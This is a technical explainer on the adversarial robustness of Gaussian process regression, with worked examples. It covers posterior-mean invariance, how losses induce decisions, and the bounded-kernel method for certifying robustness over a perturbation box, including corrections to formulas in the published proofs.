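# Adversarial robustness of Gaussian process regression: invariance of the posterior mean and the role of the variance

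## Gaussian process regression and perturbed inputs

Gaussian process regression predicts a number from examples. Given pairs of inputs and measured outputs, it returns a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the unknown output for any new input. The mean of this distribution is the prediction, and the variance measures its uncertainty. Geostatisticians call the method kriging, and the textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* also lists the name Gaussian spatial modelling. Its uses include robotics, control and biological systems, and many of them are safety-critical, as Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*.

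The adversarial robustness of a Gaussian process regression model depends on how far its prediction can move when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Interest in the problem grew out of deep learning, where researchers found in 2013 that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Work on Gaussian processes came later. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022), Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) found only heuristic analyses and some guarantees for two-class classification among earlier studies. Regression has no class label to flip, so robustness is a matter of how much the predicted number can change. The method also returns a variance, so an altered input can change the stated uncertainty too, whether or not the number itself changes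 much.

### From prior to posterior

A multivariate Gaussian distribution describes a list of uncertain numbers together with their covariances, which measure how strongly the numbers vary together. A Gaussian process (GP) extends this to functions: it is a probability distribution over functions f in which the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) gives essentially this definition in its chapter *Regression*. A function on the real line has infinitely many values, but predicting at a new input requires only the values at the training inputs and at that new input, because including further inputs does not change the joint distribution of these values.

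Two ingredients specify a GP before any data arrive. One is a mean function, which modellers commonly set to zero. The other is the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Most of the modelling goes into the kernel. A very common choice is the squared exponential, which for one-dimensional inputs is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

The kernel k(x, x′) equals 1 when the two inputs coincide, 0.61 when they lie one unit apart, 0.14 at two units and 0.01 at three. The function therefore takes nearly the same value at nearby inputs and almost independent values at distant ones. Since k(x, x) = 1, the prior variance of f is 1 at every input. Functions drawn from this prior are smooth and fluctuate around zero.

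The data then narrow the distribution. Suppose that there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and that each observation yᵢ is the function value f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Rasmussen and Williams offer a picture for the noise-free case: draw functions from the prior again and again, and throw away every one that disagrees with the observations. What survives is a sample from the posterior, the distribution over functions after the data have had their effect. Nobody computes it that way, since almost every draw would go to waste. The observations and the unknown value f(x) are jointly Gaussian under the prior, and the standard rule for conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another gives the posterior exactly. It is again a GP. With a zero prior mean, its mean and variance at an input x are

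μ̄(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with t = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y,

σ̄²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x).

Here K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix, y is the column of observations, and k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each training input. The constant σ² is the noise variance, and σ̄²(x) is the posterior variance, which varies with x.

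With xᵢ held fixed, the squared exponential kernel is a bump-shaped function of x centred on the training input xᵢ. The posterior mean is a sum of n such bumps, each scaled by a weight tᵢ that may be positive or negative. The weights do not depend on x, so they are computed only once, in a matrix computation whose running time grows with the cube of n. After that, moving the input changes only the kernel values.

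The posterior variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the observations. It depends on where the training inputs lie and how noisy the measurements are, but not on the vector of observed values y, so even unusual values do not increase it. This holds for a fixed kernel and a fixed noise variance. Modellers often tune both to the data, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood (the probability density that the model assigns to the observations), and the observed values can then affect the variance.

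The posterior variance σ̄²(x) measures uncertainty about the function value f(x). The predictive variance for a new noisy measurement at x also includes the noise variance, giving σ̄²(x) + σ². The mean is the same in both cases.

### A model with two observations

A small model can illustrate most of what follows. It has one-dimensional inputs, the squared exponential kernel above, and noise variance 0.1. Its two observations are −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1.

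The kernel value between the two training inputs is exp(−2) = 0.1353. Each diagonal entry of K + σ²I is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and each off-diagonal entry is 0.1353. Inverting this matrix gives 0.9231 on the diagonal and −0.1136 off it. Multiplying by y = (−1, 1) yields the weights t = (−1.0366, 1.0366), and so

μ̄(x) = 1.0366 [exp(−(x − 1)²/2) − exp(−(x + 1)²/2)].

The posterior mean is an upright bump over x = 1 and an inverted bump of the same size over x = −1.

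At x = 1 the upright bump has height exp(0) = 1 and the inverted one subtracts exp(−2) = 0.1353, so the mean is 1.0366 × 0.8647 = 0.896. For the variance, k(1) = (0.1353, 1). The data reduce the prior variance of 1 by 0.9231 × (0.1353² + 1²) − 2 × 0.1136 × 0.1353 = 0.909, which leaves a posterior variance of 0.091. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table.

| Input x | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Predictive variance |
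|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.404 | 0.504 |
| 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.249 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.091 | 0.191 |
| 1.5 | 0.869 | 0.288 | 0.388 |

The mean at x = 1 falls short of the observed value 1, mainly because the model attributes part of that observation to noise. The chapter *Gaussian Processes*, from a Cambridge University Press textbook on Bayesian optimisation, shows that a single observation whose correlation with f(x) is ρ multiplies the prior standard deviation by √(1 − ρ²), whatever the value observed. For the observation at x = 1 and the function value at the same place, ρ² = 1/1.1, so that observation alone would give a mean of 0.909 and a variance of 0.091. The observation at x = −1 lowers the mean slightly, to 0.896, and changes the variance only in the fourth decimal place, because two units is already quite far for this kernel. At x = 4, three units from the nearest observation,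 the mean is 0.012 and the variance 0.9999, practically the same as under the prior.

The posterior puts f(1) between 0.31 and 1.49 with 95% probability. The 95% interval for a new measurement at x = 1 is wider, from 0.04 to 1.75.

The example also illustrates that the posterior variance does not depend on the observed values. If the observation at x = −1 changes from −1 to 1, both observations equal 1 and the weights become (0.8095, 0.8095). The inverted bump turns upright and the posterior mean at x = 0 rises from 0 to 0.982, but the posterior variance there stays at 0.404.

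### Perturbed inputs

Suppose the training data and kernel are fixed, and a user wants to evaluate the model at a test input x*. An adversary replaces x* with another input x, for example by tampering with a sensor, and the user receives the prediction for x. This is an adversarial perturbation at prediction time, in which the adversary chooses only where the fitted function is evaluated. Corrupted training data and outliers are a different threat, because they act before or during training and change the function itself.

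The adversary must be limited, since someone who could submit any input could produce any prediction the model can make. Cardelli and colleagues and Patanè and colleagues both express the limit as a compact set of inputs that contains the test point. This set is the perturbation region T. Compact means closed and bounded, and a continuous function on a compact set attains a smallest and a largest value there, so some input in T produces the worst case. A worst-case statement about T also applies to accidental errors, such as those of a faulty instrument, provided T covers all of them.

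The usual shape for T is a box,

T = [x* − γ, x* + γ],

in which every coordinate of the input may move up or down by at most γ, independently of the others. Another name for it is the ℓ∞ ball of radius γ, after the norm that measures a vector by its largest coordinate in absolute value. Rasmussen and Williams use GP regression to predict a joint torque of a robot arm from 21 inputs: the positions, velocities and accelerations of seven joints. If an adversary could shift each of those readings by γ, then T would be a 21-dimensional box with more than two million corners. The input at a corner lies at a straight-line distance of γ√21, about 4.6γ, from x*, so an ℓ∞ box in many dimensions allows much larger total displacements than the single number γ might suggest. T may also leave some coordinates alone. In their experiments on images Patanè and colleagues let only a few salient pixels vary,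 to keep the computation manageable. Boxes are convenient for computation, and they cost little in generality, because a finite collection of boxes can cover any compact region with as little excess as one likes.

Whether a given γ is large depends on the kernel. Rasmussen and Williams describe the characteristic length-scale of a GP as roughly the distance one has to move in input space before the function value can change significantly. For the kernel of the two-observation model, that distance is about one unit. If x* = 1 and γ = 0.5, then T = [0.5, 1.5], and moving the input to the left end of T lowers the posterior mean from 0.896 to 0.578, a drop of 0.318. With a length-scale of 0.3 and nothing else changed, the bumps would be narrower and the same move would lower the mean from 0.909 to 0.227, a drop more than twice as large. The units of the input matter for the same reason, and γ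 is hard to interpret without the length-scale.

At the right end of T the mean is 0.869, only 0.027 below its value at x*. Someone who acts on the posterior mean would hardly notice this change, but the posterior variance more than triples, from 0.091 to 0.288, because the input has moved away from the data. The values at x* and the two ends also do not determine the range of the mean over T. The mean is still rising at x = 1 and has fallen below 0.896 by x = 1.5, so it peaks between these inputs, at a point not in the table.

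## Why the posterior mean is the decision, and what its invariance means

A Gaussian process returns a whole distribution at each input, but a user who has to act on it usually needs one number, such as a torque to apply. Bayesian decision theory supplies that number. The user specifies a loss L(y, a), the cost of acting on the value a when the output turns out to be y, and picks the a with the smallest expected loss under the predictive distribution. Patanè and colleagues call this value the model decision and write it ŷ(x):

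ŷ(x) = argminₐ ∫ L(y, a) p(y | x, data) dy.

The loss is not used to fit the model, so two users with the same posterior can act on different numbers if their losses differ. A claim that "the decision" is robust is therefore incomplete unless the loss is specified.

### The decision under squared loss

Take L(y, a) = (y − a)². Writing y − a as (y − μ̄(x)) + (μ̄(x) − a) and expanding the square gives a cross term whose expectation is zero, because y deviates from its own mean by zero on average. What remains is

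E[(y − a)²] = σ̄²(x) + σ² + (μ̄(x) − a)².

The user controls only the last term and removes it by choosing a = μ̄(x). The remaining expected loss is the predictive variance, which does not affect the choice of a. In the two-observation model at x = 1, the decision is 0.896 and the expected squared error is 0.191.

By the same identity, replacing the true input x* with x adds (μ̄(x) − μ̄(x*))² to the expected squared loss under the predictive distribution at x*, whatever the variance at either input. For example, suppose the true input is 1 and an adversary submits 0.5. The user then acts on the posterior mean at 0.5, which is 0.578, and the expected loss rises by about half, from 0.191 to 0.191 + 0.318² = 0.292.

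### Other losses that lead to the mean

Patanè and colleagues treat squared loss as the canonical case and say that the posterior mean is the optimal decision under any symmetric loss. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee this, but for a Gaussian predictive distribution the mean is optimal if the loss depends only on the size of the error, |y − a|, and never decreases as that size grows, provided the expected loss is finite.

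For any level s, the outcomes y whose loss is at most s form an interval centred on a, and its width does not depend on a. Under a bell curve, an interval of given width has the most probability when it is centred on the peak. Choosing a = μ̄(x) therefore maximises the probability that the loss is at most s. Because this holds for every s, the same choice minimises the expected loss. The argument covers absolute error, for which the minimum expected loss is about 0.80 predictive standard deviations, and a pass-or-fail loss that is 0 when the error is within some tolerance and 1 otherwise.

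The posterior mean can be the wrong decision if a symmetric loss decreases as the error grows. Let y be the position of an obstacle along a line and a the point at which a robot crosses that line. The loss is 1 if the two are within 0.5 of each other and 0 otherwise. This loss is symmetric in the error, but by the same interval argument the mean is now the worst choice, because the interval centred there is the most likely to contain the obstacle. With the predictive distribution at x = 1, which has mean 0.896 and standard deviation 0.437, a robot that crosses at the mean hits the obstacle with probability 0.75. Crossing two units further along reduces that probability to about 3 in 10,000.

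Symmetry is not necessary either. A Bregman loss is the vertical gap between a convex function φ at y and the tangent line to φ drawn at a:

L(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a).

With φ(y) = y², the Bregman loss is squared loss. With φ(y) = eʸ it is asymmetric. For a = 0, the loss is 0.718 if the output is 1 and 0.368 if the output is −1. The expected loss still depends on a only through the gap φ(μ̄) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(μ̄ − a), which is never negative and is zero at a = μ̄. *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* shows that the mean is optimal for every Bregman loss, whatever the distribution, and that under mild conditions no other loss has this property. Absolute error is not a Bregman loss and is minimised by the median, which equals the mean here because a Gaussian is symmetric.

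So this argument depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. If a modeller fits a GP to the logarithms of the measurements but wants a small squared error in the original units, the predictive distribution in those units is no longer Gaussian, and the best prediction depends on the posterior variance as well as the mean.

It is open to dispute how many real decisions meet these conditions. Granger (1999) argued in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* that forecasts based on conditional means are optimal only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally have to provide the whole predictive distribution. If underestimating a load incurs a larger loss than overestimating it, the optimal forecast differs from the mean by an amount that depends on the spread of the distribution, as *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* describes. The mean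 may then be robust, but the user does not act on it. For the losses covered above, the mean is the right object to study.

### The definition

Patanè and colleagues define robustness for decisions in general and then specialise it. A GP is δ-adversarially robust in the perturbation region T at x*, with respect to the decision induced by the loss L, if and only if

‖ŷ(x*) − ŷ(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in T.

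The norm measures differences between outputs, and it is a separate choice from the norm that gives T its shape. With a single output it is just the absolute value. For regression under the canonical loss, ŷ is the posterior mean, and the condition becomes

‖μ̄(x*) − μ̄(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in T.

The property must hold for every x in T, so a single input at which the mean has moved by more than δ disproves it. A search that finds no such input does not prove the property, however long it runs, because T usually contains infinitely many points.

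In classification the decision is a label. The distance between labels 1 and 3 has no meaning, so the useful requirement is that the label not change at all, which corresponds to δ = 0. A classifier can meet this requirement because its decision is constant within each region and changes only at the boundaries between regions.

A regression model has no such plateaus. Its posterior mean varies continuously, and δ = 0 would require it to be constant over T. With the squared exponential kernel and a zero prior mean, this happens only if every observation is zero. The posterior mean is then a finite sum of Gaussian functions, which can be constant on an interval only if it is constant everywhere. Since the sum also tends to zero far from the data, that constant must be zero, which requires every observation to be zero. In all other cases, the user has to choose a positive tolerance.

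### Reduction to a minimum and a maximum

Nobody has to compare μ̄(x*) with the mean at every other input separately. With a single output, the largest change over T comes from one of the two extremes of the posterior mean:

max |μ̄(x) − μ̄(x*)| = max { μ̄max − μ̄(x*), μ̄(x*) − μ̄min },

where μ̄min and μ̄max are the smallest and largest values of μ̄ over T. The model is δ-robust exactly when δ is at least this large.

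For the two-observation model with x* = 1 and T = [0.5, 1.5], the minimum of μ̄ over T is 0.578, at the left end. The maximum is 0.924, at x ≈ 1.20, which is the positive solution of x tanh x = 1 and is found by setting the derivative of μ̄ to zero. An adversary can therefore raise the prediction by at most 0.028 and lower it by at most 0.318, so the model is δ-robust at x* = 1 exactly when δ ≥ 0.318.

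In their experiments, Patanè and colleagues report a slightly different quantity, the width of the range, which they also call δ. They compute it as an upper bound on the maximum minus a lower bound on the minimum. The true width in the example is 0.924 − 0.578 = 0.346. The decisions at any two inputs in T differ by at most this width, whichever input is the clean one. The width is at least the largest change from x* and at most twice that change, so the two measures are similar, but they are not interchangeable when a specification fixes a tolerance.

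A model with m outputs has m posterior means, so there are 2m extremes to find. One of the experiments by Patanè and colleagues uses a water-quality data set with 14 outputs, which requires 28 optimisation problems for each test input. For each output, they take whichever extreme lies further from the posterior mean at x*, collect these values in a vector, and measure its distance from μ̄(x*). The model is δ-robust if this distance is at most δ.

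With several outputs, this test can be stricter than the definition, because different outputs may reach their extremes at different inputs. Suppose one output changes by at most 0.3, reached at the left end of T, and the other by at most 0.4, reached at the right end, and that they never both change at the same input. The largest Euclidean change at any input is then 0.4, but combining the two maxima in one vector gives √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. With the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change in any single output, both calculations give 0.4.

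The choice of output norm also affects what a tolerance means. If all 14 outputs move by 0.1, the change is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.37 in the Euclidean norm and 1.4 in the ℓ₁ norm. The Euclidean norm suits squared loss summed over the outputs, because the squared norm of the change is then the added expected loss.

If a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum are both within δ of μ̄(x*), the model is δ-robust, so a proof of robustness does not need the exact extremes. If either bound is further away, no conclusion follows, because the bound may be loose. Finding such bounds is difficult because the posterior mean is in general a nonlinear function with several peaks and troughs, and no general method finds the exact global extremes of such functions.

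### Prediction, decision and the missing variance

Patanè and colleagues note that, unlike in classification, their regression definition depends only on the most likely function, not on the model's variance. A Gaussian density is highest at its mean, so at any finite set of inputs the most probable joint values of the function are those of μ̄. Kernel ridge regression, which has no posterior, produces the same curve by minimising the squared errors on the data plus a penalty on roughness. Under the definition, a GP and a kernel ridge model with the same curve are equally robust.

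If the adversary in the two-observation model can only move the input upwards from x* = 1, so that T = [1, 1.5], the model is δ-robust for δ = 0.03, even though the expected squared loss under the model doubles by the right end of T. Ignoring this increase doesn't change the action of a user with squared loss who must act on some number regardless, but it matters to a user who would do something else when the uncertainty is high, such as take a second measurement.

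The contrast with classification is also weaker than the remark suggests. A GP classifier passes a latent Gaussian variable through a function that turns it into a probability, and a larger latent variance pulls the class probabilities closer together. With three or more classes, this can change which class is most probable. With two classes, it doesn't change the predicted label if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the function is the probit (the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian). The probability of a class then exceeds one half exactly when its latent mean is positive, so the variance affects only the confidence, much as in regression.

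Patanè's Oxford thesis, *On the adversarial robustness of Gaussian processes* (2020), derives two notions of adversarial robustness from the distinction between a Bayesian model's prediction, which is a distribution, and its decision, which is a single value extracted from that distribution. If the predictive distribution is the same at two inputs, so is the decision, whatever the loss. But two inputs can have the same decision and different predictive distributions, as the interval from 1 to 1.5 illustrates. Patanè and colleagues similarly distinguish their guarantees on the decision from earlier guarantees on the posterior, which concern the probability that a function sampled from the posterior stays close to its value at x*.

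### Choosing the region and the tolerance

The region T should follow from what the adversary can do. An attacker who controls one sensor out of 21 can move the input only along a line segment, so a 21-dimensional box would greatly overstate the attacker's power. If instruments have different error margins, the box should have different side lengths. Published experiments tend to be less specific. Patanè and colleagues use γ = 0.1 to compare robustness across all five of their data sets. They standardise the water-quality data, so for that data set the perturbation is a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 16 inputs. That setting is reasonable for comparing models, but judging whether a real attacker or faulty probe would stay within it requires knowledge of water monitoring.

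A larger region can only make the required tolerance larger or leave it unchanged. For the two-observation model at x* = 1 the dependence looks like this:

| γ | T | Range of the posterior mean | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.9, 1.1] | 0.861 to 0.917 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | [0.75, 1.25] | 0.781 to 0.924 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | [0.5, 1.5] | 0.578 to 0.924 | 0.318 |
| 1 | [0, 2] | 0 to 0.924 | 0.896 |
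| 2.5 | [−1.5, 3.5] | −0.924 to 0.924 | 1.820 |

The smallest δ stops growing beyond the last row, because T already contains the highest and lowest points of the whole curve. Any region therefore satisfies a tolerance of 1.82 or more, so we learn nothing about the adversary from a guarantee at that level.

The property is also defined for a single test input, so certifying one input is weak evidence about the others. With γ = 0.5, the smallest δ is 0.318 at x* = 1, 0.578 at x* = 0, where the curve is steepest, and 0.177 at the peak near x* = 1.2.

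The definition is centred on the clean input, which a user who suspects tampering does not have. The user can instead compute the range of μ̄ over a box of the same size around the received input. This range contains the decision for the clean input, because if x lies within γ of x* in every coordinate, then x* also lies within γ of x.

The tolerance δ should depend on the consequences of a wrong prediction. Under squared loss, any perturbation in T adds at most δ² to a δ-robust model's expected loss, as judged by the predictive distribution at x*. Under absolute error, it adds at most δ. A user who can accept an extra expected squared error of 0.04 can therefore set δ = 0.2. At that tolerance, the two-observation model passes at γ = 0.25 and fails at γ = 0.5. The model's error on clean inputs also helps in choosing δ. On the standardised water-quality data, Patanè and colleagues obtained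 a mean absolute error of about 0.15, so it would be odd to insist on δ = 0.01, a fifteenth of that error.

### Invariance without accuracy

A model that returns the same number for every input is δ-robust with δ = 0 in every region. Far from its data, a GP reverts to the prior and comes close to this behaviour. In the two-observation model at x* = 6, with γ = 0.5, the mean changes by less than 0.0001 over T. Under the definition, x* = 6 is therefore far more robust than x* = 1, although the model has learned almost nothing about the function there.

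A modeller can also increase robustness by fitting the data badly. In the example, raising the assumed noise variance from 0.1 to 10 multiplies the whole posterior mean by 0.089. The smallest δ at x* = 1 drops from 0.318 to 0.028, but the model now predicts 0.08 at an input where the observed value was 1.

Accuracy and invariance conflict where the true function is steep. Suppose the true function g changes by D between x* and some x in T. If the model's error is at most e at both inputs, its prediction must change by at least D − 2e. A δ-robust model must therefore have an error of at least (D − δ)/2 at one of the two inputs. If D = 1 and δ = 0.2, that error is at least 0.4.

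Whether a change in the prediction is harmful depends on what the adversary altered. If someone has tampered with a thermometer, the temperature hasn't changed, so the right answer is still g(x*) and any movement of the prediction away from it is an error. If someone has heated the tank, the right answer is now g(x), and the prediction should change too. Work on image classifiers can usually ignore this distinction, because a perturbation too small to see does not turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. In regression, however, a small real change in the input normally changes the right answer. The inequality is the same in both cases, so the modeller has to decide which one T describes before treating a large δ as a fault.

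## Bounding the posterior mean over a region

A proof of δ-robustness needs a lower bound on the minimum of the posterior mean μ̄ over T and an upper bound on its maximum. To find them, Patanè and colleagues construct one function that lies below μ̄ everywhere in T and another that lies above it, both simple enough that a computer can find their extremes directly. These bounds are enough for regression under squared loss. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), bounds on the mean were an intermediate step, because the probability of a class also depends on the posterior variance.

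### What continuity, compactness and smoothness contribute

The minimum and maximum exist because μ̄ is continuous and T is compact. They might not exist if the region is unbounded. For example, with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the posterior mean is a straight line through the origin, which has no maximum over the real numbers unless its slope is zero.

Because T is compact, it can also be covered with finitely many boxes, whatever its shape. If the d-dimensional input space is divided into a grid of cubes with side s, the cubes that touch T cover it. Every point in these cubes lies within s√d of T, so a finer grid covers less space outside T. The smallest of the boxes' lower bounds is a lower bound for T, and the largest of their upper bounds is an upper bound. These bounds remain valid even though the extra space can make them looser. A method for one box is therefore enough, and T is a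 single box from here on.

We can't tell from either property how large the extremes are. A continuous function can have a narrow spike between any two inputs where we evaluate it, however close together. To rule out such spikes, we need to know something about how the function bends between those inputs. For a GP with a smooth kernel, we can get this from the kernel's formula.

### Separating the kernel into two functions

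The method starts by writing the kernel as one function applied to another:

k(x, xᵢ) = ψ(φ(x, xᵢ)).

The inner function φ condenses the two inputs into a single number, and ψ converts that number into a covariance. For the squared exponential kernel with d inputs,

φ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ θⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² and ψ(φ) = s² exp(−φ),

where s² is the prior variance and θⱼ determines how quickly the covariance falls along coordinate j. In the two-observation model, θ = ½ and s² = 1.

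Patanè and colleagues call (φ, ψ, U) a bounded kernel decomposition if it meets three conditions:

- φ is a sum of terms that each involve a single coordinate, and it is continuously differentiable along every coordinate.
- ψ is continuously differentiable and has finitely many inflection points, where a curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards.
- U is a function of coefficients c₁, …, c_N, positive or negative, with U(c) ≥ max Σᵢ cᵢφ(x, xᵢ), where the maximum is over all x in T. This must hold for any finite set of inputs xᵢ.

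The role of U is easiest to see for the squared exponential kernel. Expanding the squares gives

Σᵢ cᵢφ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ θⱼ [(Σᵢ cᵢ)xⱼ² − 2(Σᵢ cᵢxᵢⱼ)xⱼ + Σᵢ cᵢxᵢⱼ²].

The contributions of all the training points add up to one parabola per coordinate. On an interval, each parabola is largest at an endpoint or at its vertex. Adding these d maxima gives U(c), which here is the exact maximum over the box and not just an upper bound. A sum of n bumps in d dimensions can have many peaks, so its maximum cannot be found this way. The rest of the method therefore replaces ψ with straight lines, which turns weighted sums of kernel values into weighted sums of φ.

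Patanè and colleagues state that computing U for this kernel takes O(n + d) time. That looks too low, because forming the sum Σᵢ cᵢxᵢⱼ for every coordinate already takes nd multiplications. The computation is still fast. Their water-quality model has 530 training points and 16 inputs, so these sums take about 8,500 multiplications for each extreme and about 240,000 for all 28.

### Enclosing the kernel between two lines

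As x ranges over T, φ(x, xᵢ) stays within some interval [φᴸ, φᵁ]. Its ends also come from U, applied to the single input xᵢ: φᵁ = U(1) and φᴸ = −U(−1). Over this interval the method finds two straight lines in φ that enclose ψ:

aᴸ + bᴸφ ≤ ψ(φ) ≤ aᵁ + bᵁφ.

If ψ is convex, as exp(−φ) is, the curve lies below the chord joining its two ends and above any tangent. Patanè and colleagues draw the tangent at the midpoint of the interval. If ψ is concave, the chord lies below the curve and the tangent above it.

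An extra step is needed when ψ has an inflection point, for example when it is concave to the left of the point and convex to the right. The chord bounds the concave piece from below, and a tangent bounds the convex piece from below. A single line for the whole interval joins the lower of these two lines' values at the left end to the tangent's value at the right end. This line stays below ψ on both pieces. With more inflection points, one repeats the step from left to right, and the process terminates because there are finitely many of them.

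For the two-observation model on T = [0.5, 1.5], the lines are as follows.

| Training input | Range of φ | Lower line (tangent) | Upper line (chord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.125 | 0.9981 − 0.9394φ | 1 − 0.9400φ |
| −1 | 1.125 to 3.125 | 0.3732 − 0.1194φ | 0.4826 − 0.1404φ |

The two lines are never more than 0.002 apart for the training input at 1, but they are up to 0.086 apart for the one at −1, even though the kernel value there is much smaller. Because φ grows with the square of the distance, it varies more over T when the training input is further away, and a straight line approximates the curve less well over a longer interval.

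The proof in both versions of the paper contains an error in the formula for the tangent, which anyone implementing the method should correct. The tangent at the midpoint φᶜ with slope b has intercept ψ(φᶜ) − bφᶜ, but the proof gives ψ(φᴸ) − bφᴸ. The resulting line has slope b but passes through the left end of the curve. For a strictly convex ψ, it rises above the curve immediately to the right of φᴸ, so it isn't a lower bound. In the example, the printed intercept would lead to an "upper bound" of 0.844 on the posterior mean over T, although the mean at x* = 1 is 0.896.

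### Choosing lines by the sign of the weight

The next step is to combine these lines in the sum Σᵢ tᵢk(x, xᵢ). For a lower bound on the mean, a kernel value with a positive weight should be as small as possible, so the method takes its lower line. A negative weight reverses the inequality, so there the method takes the upper line. Multiplying the chosen line by tᵢ gives new coefficients

(Aᵢ, Bᵢ) = (tᵢaᵢᴸ, tᵢbᵢᴸ) if tᵢ ≥ 0, and (tᵢaᵢᵁ, tᵢbᵢᵁ) if tᵢ < 0.

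Adding over the training points gives a function that lies below μ̄ throughout T:

μ̄(x) ≥ Σᵢ Aᵢ + Σᵢ Bᵢφ(x, xᵢ).

The upper bound reverses the choice of lines. This step depends on the mean being linear in the kernel values. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse, Backes and colleagues, 2023) uses the same property to derive a different bound for classifiers.

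In the example, the training input at 1 has weight 1.0366 and the one at −1 has weight −1.0366. The lower function combines the tangent for the training input at 1 with the chord for the one at −1, and the upper function does the opposite. Substituting φ = (x − 1)²/2 and φ = (x + 1)²/2 turns each combination into a parabola, and for every x in T

0.1203 + 1.1193x − 0.4142x² ≤ μ̄(x) ≤ 0.2244 + 1.0983x − 0.4253x².

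Both parabolas open downwards, so the lower one has its minimum over T at an endpoint. That minimum is 0.576, at x = 0.5. The upper one peaks at 0.933, at x = 1.29. The posterior mean over T therefore lies in [0.576, 0.933], and its true range is [0.578, 0.924].

Drawing the tangent at the midpoint is only a convention. The upper parabola peaks where φ(x, −1) = 2.62, but the midpoint of the interval is 2.125. Redrawing that one tangent at 2.62 lowers the upper bound from 0.933 to 0.927.

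### The sign in Proposition 2

Proposition 2 of the paper turns the function below μ̄ into a number. The constants Aᵢ simply add up, but the remaining sum has to be minimised over T, and U bounds a maximum. Minimising a function is the same as maximising its negative and changing the sign of the result, so

min Σᵢ Bᵢφ(x, xᵢ) = −max Σᵢ (−Bᵢ)φ(x, xᵢ) ≥ −U(−B).

The correct lower bound is therefore

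μ̄ᴸ = Σᵢ Aᵢ − U(−B).

In the 2021 preprint, Patanè and colleagues wrote Σᵢ Aᵢ + U(B) instead. Since U(B) is at least as large as the maximum of the second sum, this expression is at least as large as the maximum of the lower function, and it may exceed the minimum of μ̄. The journal version has the correct formula and includes the change of sign in its proof. Both versions omit the factor tᵢ from the definition of the coefficients, but the lemma for multiplying the lines by the weights includes it.

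The error in the preprint would matter a great deal in practice. In the example, the formula with +U(B) gives a "lower bound" of 0.877, but the true minimum is 0.578. With the correct upper bound, this would appear to certify a tolerance of 0.037, although an adversary can move the prediction by 0.318. Applying the same formula to −μ̄ gives an "upper bound" of 0.667, which is less than the supposed lower bound, so checking the order of the two bounds would expose the mistake here.

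The upper bound on the mean requires no change of sign. It is μ̄ᵁ = Σᵢ Aᵢ + U(B), where Aᵢ and Bᵢ now come from the opposite lines.

### The certificate

With one output, the bounds certify any tolerance at least as large as

max {μ̄(x*) − μ̄ᴸ, μ̄ᵁ − μ̄(x*)}.

In the example this is the larger of 0.896 − 0.576 = 0.320 and 0.933 − 0.896 = 0.037, so the model is δ-robust for δ = 0.320. The true threshold is 0.318, which the adversary reaches at x = 0.5. The bound therefore proves that the model is robust for δ = 0.35, and x = 0.5 is a counterexample for δ = 0.3. Only tolerances between 0.318 and 0.320 remain undecided.

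Proposition 13 extends the certificate to m outputs. The test is the one already described for exact extremes, with the bounds in their place: μ̄ᵀ is the vector that holds, for each output i, whichever of μ̄ᵢᴸ and μ̄ᵢᵁ lies further from μ̄ᵢ(x*). Then

‖μ̄(x*) − μ̄(x)‖ ≤ ‖μ̄(x*) − μ̄ᵀ‖ for every x in T,

and the model is δ-robust if the right-hand side is at most δ. The proof is short. At any x in T, every output lies between its two bounds, so it differs from its value at x* by no more than the bound that is further away. An ℓₚ norm can't decrease when the entries of a vector grow in absolute value, so replacing each change with its bound can only increase the norm.

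Suppose the two-observation model has a second output with the same kernel and noise variance, for which both observations equal 1. Its mean at x* = 1 is 0.919. Over T it rises by at most 0.058, at x = 0.5, and falls by at most 0.169, at x = 1.5. The same construction gives a lower bound of 0.713 and an upper bound of 1.002, which limit the change to 0.206. In the Euclidean norm, the certificate for both outputs is

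√(0.320² + 0.206²) = 0.381.

The largest Euclidean change at any single input is 0.323, at x = 0.5. Even with the exact extremes of both outputs, Proposition 13 would give 0.360, because it combines a change at x = 0.5 with one at x = 1.5. The rest of the certificate's excess over 0.323 comes from the straight lines. Tighter bounds on each output can lower the certificate to 0.360 at best, if one applies it to T as a single box. In the ℓ∞ norm, the certificate is 0.320 and the true value is 0.318.

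### Comparison with interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is a simpler way to bound the mean. It finds the range of each kernel value separately and adds up the worst cases. On T = [0.5, 1.5], k(x, 1) lies between 0.882 and 1, and k(x, −1) lies between 0.044 and 0.325. The upper bound is then 1.0366 × (1 − 0.0439) = 0.991, compared with 0.933 from the lines. No input reaches 0.991, because k(x, 1) = 1 requires x = 1 and k(x, −1) = 0.044 requires x = 1.5. The lines give a tighter bound because both terms of the parabola use the same x.

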